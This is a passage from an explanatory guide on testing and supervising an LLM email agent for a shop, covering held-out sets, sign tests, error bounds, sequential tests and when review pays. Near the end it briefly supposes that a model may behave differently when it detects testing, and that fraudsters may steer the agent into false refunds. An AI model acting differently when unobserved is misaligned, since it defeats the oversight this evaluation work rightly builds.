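| | Regression set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Which emails | Past failures, cases that could lead to a serious error, and some typical emails the agent handles well | A random sample of all emails, including easy ones |
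| When the shop runs it | After every edit | When a version is ready for adoption |
| What the prompt's editor sees | Every draft and verdict | Only the overall result |
| How it changes | Grows with each new kind of fault | The shop replaces it with newer emails |

For each case, the shop saves the email, any earlier messages, the order record as it stood that day, and what a good reply must contain, such as a €29 refund and permission to keep the kettle. The shop shouldn't require particular wording, since many replies would be right. The pass rate on the regression set is not an estimate of how well the agent will do next week, because difficult emails are far more common in the set than in an ordinary week.

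The shop could fill the held-out set by randomly setting aside one in ten incoming emails, which gives 200 cases in five weeks. Reviewers still check the drafts for these emails, but their comments stay out of the error analysis, so about four of the 40 weekly rejections can't be used to revise the prompt. The shop should also keep all emails from one thread in the same set. Otherwise, someone could edit the prompt after reading the first half of a conversation and then test it on the second half.

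An operator choosing among several candidate prompts needs a further set of cases to choose with. In Mitra and Mahmud's main experiments, a tool used one set of cases for feedback and a second set both for feedback and for choosing the best version. Across the 17 runs that produced a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the second set, but by 5.2 points on cases the tool had never used. A small set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development cases right but differed by more than 8 points on 120 held-out cases.

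Some studies find little overfitting, where a prompt's gains on the cases used to revise it don't carry over to new ones. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) revised prompts over 100 steps on just 30 examples and found no sign of overfitting. Its method couldn't even learn labels that were consistently wrong. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) refined prompts on 150 clinical notes, then ran them once on 150 others. It found only a small gap between the two sets, although it measured agreement between prompts, not correctness. Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay result shows that a strong model can fit a prompt closely to the cases it sees, so the risk probably depends on the method and on how specific the new instructions are.

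*TextReg* (2026) associates overfitting with prompts that grow longer and accumulate narrow instructions. It also notes that a prompt may do well on held-out cases from the same source but worse on related but different ones. For example, a held-out set from September contains no returns of Christmas presents.

### How a held-out set wears out

Each time the shop edits the prompt in response to the held-out score, it fits the prompt a little more closely to the held-out emails. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data with nothing to learn. They simulated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label that amounted to a coin toss, so no rule could predict the labels more than half the time. They then split the records into a training set and a held-out set.

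Their simulated analyst looked for numbers that seemed to go with the label in the training set, and kept only those that showed the same tendency in the held-out set. A rule that combined 500 of these was right more than 63% of the time on both sets, though its true accuracy was 50%. Some random numbers passed the held-out check by luck, and the analyst kept them, so the final rule reflected chance patterns in both sets.

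The shop makes the same mistake if it tries several wordings and keeps the one with the best held-out score. Suppose it tests ten prompts on 200 cases, and each would pass 90% of emails in the long run. If their results were independent, the best of the ten would score about 93% on average. Because the prompts share the same 200 cases, their results would be partly linked, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

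Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm that controls access to the held-out set. If a rule scores about the same on both sets, the analyst learns only that. If the scores differ, she gets an answer with random noise added. In the coin-toss experiment, this prevented the false result. The formal guarantee needs far more cases than a shop would have, but the shop can still limit what the held-out set reveals. A colleague could run the set and report only whether the new version did at least as well as the old one, since a detailed list of failed emails would reveal far more. Ten yes-or-no answers can form only 1,024 different sequences, which limits how closely the edits can fit chance features of the set.

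### Comparing two prompts case by case

Suppose the shop runs both prompts on its 200 held-out cases, and graders who don't know which prompt produced which draft find that the old one passes 170 and the new one 180. The totals leave out how many individual results changed:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 162 | 8 |
| **Old prompt fails** | 18 | 12 |

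The 174 cases with the same result under both prompts don't help to decide which is better. The sign test uses only the 26 that changed. If neither prompt were better, each changed case would be as likely to be a fix as a new failure, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8, in either direction, is

*p* = 2 × [C(26, 18) + C(26, 19) + … + C(26, 26)] / 2²⁶ ≈ 0.08,

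where C(26, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of 26. This is suggestive, but misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. An ordinary comparison of 85% with 90%, which ignores that both prompts faced the same emails, gives about 0.13. If the new prompt had fixed ten cases and broken none, the totals would again be 170 and 180, but *p* would be about 0.002.

While people still review every draft, the shop can reasonably adopt the new prompt on this evidence, since a mistake would mostly mean some extra editing. But someone should read the eight new failures first, whatever the *p*-value, because neither the test nor a pass rate measures how serious each failure is. If one of the eight drafts refunds €34 to a customer who paid €29, the shop should fix that before adopting the prompt. The failures may also share a cause. If five of them tell customers to keep goods that are merely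 unwanted, a narrower instruction might fix all five.

If the shop reads the failures and edits the prompt in response, the held-out set is no longer a fair test. Replacing only those eight emails would make the set easier, so the shop should move all 200 to the regression set and use a fresh sample for the next version.

In OpenAI's guide, a revised prompt replaces the old one once its score reaches a target, such as 0.8. Both of the shop's prompts would meet that target, and the rule would not reveal the eight new failures. Mitra and Mahmud found that such failures are common. In five of their nine comparisons, the number of changed cases was at least five times the net gain or loss. Four of the comparisons show the range:

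| Task | Model | Test cases | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting outside help without revealing personal details | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 |
| Following precise instructions | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 |
| Recognising hearsay | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 |
| Multiple-choice questions in six subjects | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 |

### The same prompt can pass and fail the same case

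Some of the 26 changes may have nothing to do with the new prompt. If the agent had a 90% chance of passing each of the 200 emails, two runs of the same prompt would give different results on about 36 of them. If it always passed the same 180 and always failed the other 20, the pass rate would still be 90%, but no results would change between runs.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this difference by running each task several times. They score the task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. In their hypothetical example, an airline agent approves the same refund request three times out of five, which would score only 0.04.

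One study ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task in two benchmarks. One benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service, including refunds. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording a request without changing its meaning also reduced some models' accuracy, so the shop should test a few emails in several wordings.

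Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, in 12 configurations. With identical settings, an agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero didn't remove the variation. Two of the agents had these results:

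| Agent's model | Average success per try | Solved at least once in five tries | Solved five times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

Other tests also found large variation. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), about 54% of the variance in agents' scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. These tasks take many more steps than most email replies, so the shop's agent may vary less. When Mitra and Mahmud reran one unchanged prompt on 42 short tasks, only one result changed, while an edited prompt changed ten.

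To estimate how many of the 26 changes could be chance, the shop can run the old prompt twice before testing the new one. If ten results change between those two runs, a similar number of the 26 could be chance. Then it should run each case several times with each prompt and compare the average pass rates case by case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) combines repeated runs into one score per task before pairing the scores. Five runs of 200 emails still give 200 pairs, not 1,000, because repeated runs don't add new kinds of email. An average is too lenient a measure for serious errors, so one wrong refund in five runs should count as a failure.

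Running both prompts five times on 200 cases would produce 2,000 drafts, which would take a person about 67 hours to grade at two minutes each. Software can check refund amounts, and an LLM judge can pick out drafts for a person to read. To save time, the shop could repeat only the 26 changed cases and any that involve refunds. It should judge the changed cases by the new runs alone, because it chose them based on the first run's results. Repeating only these cases would show which changes persist but miss unreliable cases that happened to pass with both prompts the first time.

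### What replaying old emails can't show

A replay works best for the first reply to a customer. Suppose the agent offered a refund under the old prompt and the customer accepted. If the agent asks under the new prompt whether she would prefer a replacement, the saved thread doesn't contain her answer, and using her real second message would make the test conversation unrealistic.

The same problem affects the agent's actions. If the revised agent looks up a delivery record that the old version never opened, the log may have no result to return. Bjarnason and colleagues found that even runs with identical settings often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and that small early differences led to different approaches, so a recorded sequence of steps may stop matching the new run almost at once. Running the agent on the live system isn't a good substitute, because staff may have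 already paid a refund and the agent might pay it again. The shop needs a test copy of its order system with the records as they stood when the email arrived.

One solution is to simulate the rest of the conversation. In τ-bench, a simulated customer with a history and a goal talks to the agent, which works on a test database. The agent succeeds if the database ends in the correct state, regardless of the steps it took. This test suits refunds, but a simulated customer may be more patient or clearer than a real one. The state listed as correct can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. The shop's own list of correct states will go out of date whenever the returns policy changes.

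A new prompt needs some time on live emails, with people still reviewing the drafts, because a replay can't measure whether real customers were satisfied. Warp describes the same limit for its social media agent, which can't post many replies, wait to see whether people trust the company more, and try again.

### Does a changed prompt restart the count?

Suppose the shop has reviewed 1,500 replies to delivery questions and is close to letting the agent send such replies without review. Then it changes the prompt's instruction on broken goods. Under the strictest rule, any change to the prompt resets the count to zero, because the 1,500 reviewed replies came from an agent that the shop no longer uses.

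The main argument for this rule is that people are bad at predicting what an edit will affect. Agrawal and colleagues had to search for trivia that would ruin a mathematics prompt, but ordinary edits do damage too. Mitra and Mahmud divided each prompt into five sections. In the seven runs for which they report round-by-round results, eleven edits changed only one section. All eleven broke at least one case that had passed before, and seven broke more cases than they fixed in the set used for feedback. Some of those changes may be due to chance, and an edit could rewrite a whole section, which is more than adding a sentence. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a small edit is harmless.

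The rule also has drawbacks. If the shop edits its prompt every week, no version will have more than 400 reviewed drafts, and many types of email will have only a handful. Staff might leave a known fault in place to preserve a long record. Discarding 1,500 verdicts because someone changed "Hi" to "Hello" also wastes evidence that is almost certainly still relevant.

A sensible compromise is to treat the count as reset until tests justify restoring it. Keeping a fixed share, such as half of the old verdicts, would be arbitrary, because an edit may matter a great deal for one type of email and not at all for another. The shop should decide separately for each type:

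| Change | Tests before the old verdicts count again | What restarts anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A greeting or a spelling correction | The regression set, run several times | Nothing, if the tests find no new faults |
| A rule for one type of email | The regression set, and repeated runs on unused cases of every type whose record the shop wants to keep | The count for the type that the rule covers |
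| A refund rule | The same tests, with every refund case correct in every run | The count for all emails that can lead to a refund |
| A full rewrite, a new tool or a different model | All the tests, to decide whether the new version is fit for supervised use | Every count |

To check that the revised prompt still handles delivery questions as well as the old one, the shop would run both prompts several times on 200 delivery emails that no one had used for editing. It should decide in advance how large a drop it could accept, such as two percentage points, and check that the results rule out a larger one. A sign test that finds no significant difference isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a real drop. Someone should also read every case that changed. Reviewing a few dozen live drafts would then help confirm that the test emails resemble current ones.

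These tests can justify keeping evidence about ordinary faults, but they are much weaker for rare, serious errors. If an edit caused an average of one wrong refund per 200 emails, a single run on 200 saved cases would miss it more than a third of the time. Repeated runs help only if the set contains the kind of email that triggers the error. For this reason, the count for refunds in the table restarts even after a perfect test.

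The table is an untested judgement. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before they promote an agent from a pilot to production, but they don't propose figures for a changed prompt. If an edit goes wrong and the shop returns to the previous version, that version's old verdicts count in full, provided the model, the tools and the quality bar are still the same and the shop recorded which version produced each draft.

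## How many reviewed drafts are enough evidence?

Suppose the shop has settled on a prompt, and reviewers have since read 300 of the agent's drafts without finding a serious error, such as a wrong refund. The agent may still make such errors. Even if it averaged one in every 500 drafts, more than half the time a run of 300 would contain none. The record rules out only error rates high enough that reviewers would very likely have found an error by now. A longer record without serious errors would rule out lower rates too.

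### The highest error rate that fits a clean record

Let *p* be the agent's true rate of serious errors, the share of drafts that would contain one over a very long run. If the drafts are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more or less likely, the probability that *n* drafts are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a good record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

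(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 300 drafts, this gives about 1.0%, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that at most 1.0% of the agent's drafts contain a serious error. The 95% means that an operator who used this method on many agents would set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this agent's serious-error rate is below 1.0%.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 cases. With fewer cases, the exact formula is better. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and similar systems,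 gives a bound of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure, compared with 15% by the rule of three. With 250 clean cases, the number in Utah's criteria for an AI that renews prescriptions, the bound is 1.2%.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be close to zero. A rate of 1.0% would mean four serious errors in a week of 400 drafts. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds makes the estimate even more pessimistic. Suppose the shop has 300 clean drafts for each of six equally common types of email. The bound for each type is 1.0%, so averaging the six gives 1.0% for all email, but pooling all 1,800 clean drafts gives a bound of 0.17%.

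Pooling can also make a record look better than it is. The agent can only get a refund wrong in a draft that proposes one. If 45 of the 300 drafts propose refunds, the refund record is 45 clean drafts, and the bound is 6.4%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug-safety specialists can apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients, such as an age group. The shop should likewise count only the drafts in which the error was possible.

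### Records with errors in them

If reviewers find three serious errors in 300 drafts, the shop needs the highest rate at which three or fewer errors would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ + C(300, 1) *p*(1 − *p*)²⁹⁹ + C(300, 2) *p*²(1 − *p*)²⁹⁸ + C(300, 3) *p*³(1 − *p*)²⁹⁷ = 0.05.

A spreadsheet can solve this, and the answer is about 2.6%, well above the observed rate of 1%. With one error in 300 drafts, the answer would be about 1.6%, and with two, about 2.1%.

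The more familiar standard-error method is unreliable when a record contains few or no errors. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting a standard error, a measure of how much a score would vary between samples, with language model evaluations. For yes-or-no results it is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the observed share of drafts with serious errors and *n* is the number of drafts. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *s*. For three errors in 300 drafts, it runs from −0.1% to 2.1%, although a rate can't be negative. For a record with no errors, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 0%, which would mean that the agent is certain never to make a serious error.

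Miller's formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on simulated evaluations with known true scores. The 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with smaller samples. They recommend either the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian method. They consider the exact method, used for the shop's bounds above, too cautious because its intervals are wider than necessary. For serious errors, a little extra caution does no harm. On 300 clean drafts, the exact bound is 0.99% and the equivalent Wilson bound is 0.89%.

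Missed errors affect the bound far more than the choice of formula does. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse effects when a study reports none. If the shop's reviewers catch 70% of serious errors, the shop has to divide its bound by 0.7, as it did with the rejection rate, which raises the bound from the 300 clean drafts to 1.4%. If reviewers catch only 40% of wrong refunds, the bound for wrong refunds is 2.5%.

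### How many clean drafts each tolerance needs

The same equation gives the number of clean drafts needed to lower the bound to a chosen tolerance *p*: *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The last column assumes that the agent proposes 60 refunds a week and that reviewers catch every wrong one.

| Highest acceptable rate | Clean drafts if reviewers catch every serious error | Clean drafts if they catch 70% | Time to collect at 60 refunds a week |
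|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 1 week |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,279 | 50 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 42,795 | Almost 10 years |

A tolerance ten times as strict needs ten times as many drafts. For a tolerance of 0.1%, a single serious error raises the requirement from about 3,000 drafts to about 4,700. While the shop collects these drafts, it will probably change its prompt, its returns policy or the underlying model, and each change may restart the count.

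Review alone therefore can't exclude very rare errors. The shop could show within a couple of months that the agent gets fewer than 1% of refunds wrong, but it could never show by counting errors in reviewed drafts that the agent gets fewer than 1 in 10,000 wrong. If the shop needs that level of safety, it needs another safeguard, such as having the payment system block any refund above the amount paid.

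### Why stopping at the first good result misleads

A manager who recalculates the bound every day and stops the review as soon as it falls below 1% gives the agent many chances to pass by luck, even though each calculation is correct. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 1%, so the agent should pass no more than 5% of the time. If the manager checks after every draft, the agent passes if it makes no errors in the first 299 drafts, at most one in 473, two in 628 or three in 773. The probability that it passes within 773 drafts, or about two weeks, is 11%, and this keeps rising as long as the manager keeps checking.

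Restarting the count after each error is worse. An agent with a 1% error rate will eventually produce 299 clean drafts in a row. On average, this takes about 1,900 drafts, or less than five weeks. Restarting is reasonable if the shop changed the prompt in response to the error. But if ten such changes had no effect and the shop tested 299 new drafts after each one, the agent would have a 40% chance of passing at least once.

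*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) presents a software package that ends evaluations of language models once the results seem settled, and warns of a similar risk, that a test may end before a rare but important event has occurred. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the package by default multiplies its uncertainty estimate by five, which delays stopping. Serious errors in the shop's drafts are also rare, so an early run of clean drafts can make the results seem settled.

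#### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test for industrial quality control that allows a check after every item. The shop first chooses a serious-error rate it would accept, say 1%, and one it wants to rule out, say 3%. After each draft, it calculates how many times more likely the record so far would be at 1% than at 3%. A clean draft multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, and a serious error divides it by three.

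To keep both kinds of mistake at about 5%, the agent passes when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and fails when it falls to 1/19. The shop keeps reviewing while the ratio is between those limits. If no draft has a serious error, the ratio reaches 19 after ln 19 / ln(0.99/0.97) drafts, which rounds up to 145. Each serious error takes about 54 more clean drafts to offset.

| Serious errors so far | Passes once there are this many clean drafts | Fails if the latest error comes after this many clean drafts or fewer |
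|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | Cannot fail yet |
| 1 | 199 | Cannot fail yet |
| 2 | 252 | Cannot fail yet |
| 3 | 306 | 17 |
| 4 | 360 | 71 |

Frequent checking doesn't undermine this test. Any record that passes is at least 19 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 3%. The probabilities of all passing records add up to at most 1 at a rate of 1%, so they add up to at most 1/19 at a rate of 3%. The chance of passing at a rate of 3% is therefore at most 5.3%, no matter when the test stops.

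The test also saves time. It takes roughly 290 drafts on average if the true rate is 1% and 200 if it is 3%, while a test with a fixed number of drafts would need a little over 500 for the same protection. *Physical AI* reports a similar benefit in robotics, where a sequential test comparing two robot controllers needed up to 32% fewer trials.

The test distinguishes a serious error rate of 1% from one of 3%, so an agent with a rate of 2% could pass or fail. By the earlier formula, 145 clean drafts show only that the rate is below about 2.0%. If the shop's tolerance is 1%, it should make 1% the rate to rule out and choose a lower rate, such as 0.3%, as the one it would be happy with. If reviewers catch only 70% of serious errors, then instead of testing 1% against 3%, the shop should test 0.7% against 2.1%. That takes 208 clean drafts, plus 77 for each error found.

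A confidence sequence is an alternative that doesn't require two rates. It gives a bound on the error rate after every draft, and all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence, so the shop can stop at any time. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simple version to limit how often a model makes things up. That version is too loose for rare errors because its width doesn't shrink as the error rate falls. After 300 clean drafts, the shop's bound would be 9.9%, and it would need about 32,000 clean drafts to reach 1%.

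The shop may have to decide before a test has finished. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, allows for this with a third verdict, "inconclusive", alongside pass and fail. In its example, an agent has to succeed at least 85% of the time, but after 50 trials the lower end of the confidence interval is 78.9%, so the verdict is inconclusive. If the shop gets this verdict, people should keep reviewing the drafts.

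### Many emails about one faulty product

All these calculations assume the drafts are independent. Suppose the shop has sold a batch of kettles with faulty lids, and 200 of the 300 emails are about them. If the agent answers one of these correctly, it will probably answer the others correctly too, so the other 199 add little evidence. If all 200 drafts were certain to be right or wrong together, they would count as one. The record would then contain only 101 independent drafts, and the bound would rise from 1.0% to 2.9%.

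Most cases fall between complete independence and this extreme. If the emails come in groups of *m*, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

Here *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar results are within a group. It is 0 if results in the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if all emails in a group give the same result. With 30 groups of ten emails and a *ρ* of 0.2, 300 drafts provide as much evidence as about 107 independent ones, and the bound for a clean record is 2.8%.

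Grouped questions can make evaluations of language models much less precise. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions provided only about as much evidence as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, with about three questions per passage, the standard error rose by only 10%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 100 mathematics problems from a set in which many problems differ only in details such as names and numbers. Scores typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between samples when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions of each. Results on versions of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. The correlation was only about 0.04 for programming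 tasks from the same software project, but 40 tasks from two projects still provided only about as much evidence as 26 tasks chosen at random. Emails about one broken kettle are probably more like versions of a template, since customers describe the same fault and the same policy applies.

A clean record gives no information about *ρ*, because every draft has the same result. Miller's adjusted formula gives a standard error of zero here too. The shop can instead estimate *ρ* from ordinary faults, which are common enough to show whether they cluster by product, although serious errors may cluster differently. Qiu also estimates the correlation from other results. When all 40 programming tasks came from one project, intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score 83% of the time. Widening them using the earlier results of ten other systems raised this to about 95%. Intervals made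 by resampling whole projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample.

The simplest precaution is to collect a more varied record. The shop could count at most five emails about any one fault and require the record to cover several weeks. It should apply the same limit to Wald's test, since an agent shouldn't pass with 145 clean drafts if most are about one kettle.

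### Starting from results on similar tasks

The bounds above do not account for what the shop knew before it reviewed the 300 drafts. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each error rate seemed before the review, and updates it with the review results. If the prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible, the result is almost the same as the rule of three. An informative prior, based on results from similar tasks, can give a very different answer.

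Suppose the agent has already drafted replies about exchanges, and the shop counts that experience as equivalent to seeing one serious error in 200 refund drafts. A common prior for this is the beta distribution Beta(1, 199), which has an average of 0.5%. Each clean draft adds one to the second number, so after 300 clean refund drafts the distribution is Beta(1, 499). This gives a 95% probability that the refund error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/499), or 0.6%. The prior lowers the bound as much as 199 extra clean drafts would, so the shop could reach a bound of 1% with 100 clean refund drafts instead of 299.

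In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue for such priors with the example of a contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given a new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues used a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. Adding the 167 patients lowered that 95% limit to 0.11%.

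They also argue that supposedly neutral priors aren't neutral when nothing has gone wrong yet. A prior that treats all rates equally gives even odds that the new agent harms more than half of patients, which nobody believes. After 20 clean cases, the 95% limit ranges from almost zero to 13.3%, depending on which standard "neutral" prior the analyst picks.

A cautious bound can also mislead when used in a further calculation. In one screening programme for a rare disorder, a newborn girl was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three's upper limit as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder. Using the average from an informative prior gave 5.3%. The upper limit assumed a higher rate of false positives, which made the disorder seem less likely.

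Bowyer and colleagues prefer priors that treat all scores equally, so that the results alone determine the error bars. They acknowledge that an informative prior can narrow the range, but say that the information needed to choose one well is usually unavailable or unreliable, and that an arbitrary choice can introduce bias. The shop's prior has this problem because exchanges don't involve working out how much a customer paid after a voucher, so a good record on exchanges may be weak evidence about refunds. If the agent got 2% of refunds wrong, it would have a 13% chance of producing 100 clean drafts, but only about a 0.2% chance of producing 299.

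The shop may also choose too generous a prior because it wants to spend less time on review. That risk is tolerable for ordinary faults, where a prior from similar emails can save weeks. For serious errors, the shop should base its decision on the refund record alone and use the prior to plan how long the review is likely to take. If it does use a prior for the decision, it should choose the prior before the review starts, record the reasons, and check whether the agent would still pass if the older results counted for half as much.

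### What no count can show

If one in 500 emails is of a particular kind, there is a 55% chance that a sample of 300 will include none. The bound allows for this as long as the mix of emails stays the same, because a kind that rare can't add more than 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. The bound no longer applies if the shop starts selling gift cards and a tenth of its emails are soon about them. *Physical AI* likewise notes that zero-failure bounds don't establish how a system will perform when conditions change.

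The shop can estimate how likely it is to meet a new kind of fault, as long as the mix of cases stays the same. The Good–Turing method, published in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. The shop rejected 40 of its 400 drafts, and two of those each had a kind of fault found in no other draft. The estimated chance that the next draft contains a new kind of fault is therefore 2/400, or about 0.5%.

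*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a bound that stays valid however often a developer checks it. The method, which is related to Wald's, works like a series of bets that the chance of a new kind of failure is below a threshold. Each session without a new kind increases the winnings, each new kind reduces them, and testing can stop once the winnings are large enough. In a trial on records of real coding-agent sessions, which had 538 kinds of failure, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a new kind in the next session was below 10%.

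In another version, an LLM judge did most of the checking. This cut the number of sessions that needed a reliable label from 3,045 to 896, but raised the total number of sessions to 8,943. Li and colleagues' method can also adjust for a changed mix of tasks if the developer knows how the mix has changed. The shop could use this if it expected twice as many refund requests in January, but the method can't adjust for gift-card emails if there were none in the record.

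Review also changes the cases the agent handles. If a reviewer corrects a wrong delivery date, the customer replies to the corrected email, so the agent rarely has to continue a conversation after its own mistake. Once it acts alone, it will have to continue those conversations, and some customers may learn which requests succeed and keep trying.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeated attempts matter when testing whether an agent could complete a dangerous task. In one example, the task has four steps, and the agent has failed all ten attempts at each. If every later failure sends it back to the start, this record is enough evidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over as many as 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress after a failure, that limit holds for only ten attempts. Similarly,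 a fraudster who has to start again with each email is less dangerous to the shop than one who can get the agent to accept a false order date and then ask for a refund based on it.

If we treat reviewed drafts as evidence, we also assume that the agent will behave the same way when nobody is checking, but a model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state a similar assumption, that success rates in real use will be no higher than those measured in an audit, and acknowledge that the audit doesn't test it.

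## Which tasks should an agent be allowed to do without review?

An error rate of 1% may be tolerable for delivery dates but ruinous for large refunds. To decide which tasks can go without review, the shop has to compare the cost of review with the harm from the errors it prevents.

### When review pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of drafts that contain an error, *s* the reviewers' sensitivity, *C* the cost of an error that gets out and *r* the cost of reviewing one draft. On average, reviewing a draft prevents a loss of *psC*, so review pays while

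*p* × *s* × *C* > *r*, or *p* > *r* / (*sC*).

Suppose a review costs €2, reviewers catch 70% of errors, and a wrong refund costs the shop €150 on average, counting staff time and lost customers. Review saves more than it costs when the error rate is above 2 / (0.7 × 150), or about 1.9%. If 2% of refunds are wrong, reviewing 1,000 of them costs €2,000 and catches 14 of the 20 errors, which saves €2,100. If 1% are wrong, the same €2,000 saves only €1,050.

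Some errors cost far more. A fraudster might pose as a business customer and ask for a €5,000 refund to a new bank account, and if the agent pays, the money is gone. The threshold for this error is about 0.06%, or one draft in 1,750. The shop would need about 7,500 clean drafts to show that the agent's error rate is that low. It may get only ten such requests a month, so it will never have that evidence, but reviewing all ten costs only €20.

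For ordinary faults, the shop can use its best estimate of *p*, because the rule compares average costs. For serious errors, the upper confidence bound is safer, because the best estimate is zero when the record shows no errors.

Poor reviewing also raises the threshold. If reviewers catch only 40% of wrong refunds, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below 3.3%. The higher threshold doesn't make the agent any safer, so the shop should look for a better check rather than simply drop this one. The rule also leaves out the value of reviewers' verdicts for improving the prompt. While the shop is still revising its prompt, it may be worth reading drafts that the rule would let through.

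### Harm to other people and harm without a price

The cost of an error should include harm to everyone it affects. If the agent gives a customer the phone number of the neighbour who signed for her parcel, the harm falls on the neighbour. He may not be a customer and may never learn who gave out his number, so the shop may lose nothing. An operator that counted only its own losses would then see no reason to check for such leaks.

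Other harms arguably shouldn't be weighed against reviewers' time at all. If a customer asks whether a kettle with a cracked base is safe to use, a wrong answer could injure her, and risking that to save reading time seems wrong. So does treating a legal duty as optional whenever the expected fine is small. The opposing argument is that reviewers have limited hours, so an operator who refuses to weigh these harms still does so implicitly by choosing what reviewers read.

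The shop can calculate what it pays to prevent one dangerous reply, which is *r* / (*ps*). If one safety answer in 2,000 is dangerous, this is about €5,700. A manager can then decide whether that is worth paying without putting a price on an injury. Few customers ask about safety, so the shop could have a person approve every safety answer.

### What reversibility changes

An error that the shop catches in time to undo costs only the repair. Suppose a parcel sent to a wrong address costs €150. If staff notice 80% of wrong address changes before the parcel leaves, and fix each for €5, the average cost of a wrong change is 0.8 × €5 + 0.2 × €150, or €34. The threshold rises from 1.9% to 8.4%. The shop can justify giving the agent more autonomy by making errors easier to undo, for example by holding each refund for a few hours before paying it.

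Amazon Web Services' guidance for its cloud customers, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, takes medium-risk actions while keeping the operator informed, and needs explicit approval for anything high-risk or irreversible.

Taken literally, the last category is too broad for the shop. An email can't be unsent, so a person would have to approve every reply forever, including one that gives a delivery date a day too early. Under the cost rule, the agent can act without review if an error would do little harm, even if the error can't be undone.

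### Why autonomy should depend on the task

Sorting the shop's work by cost and reversibility gives very different thresholds:

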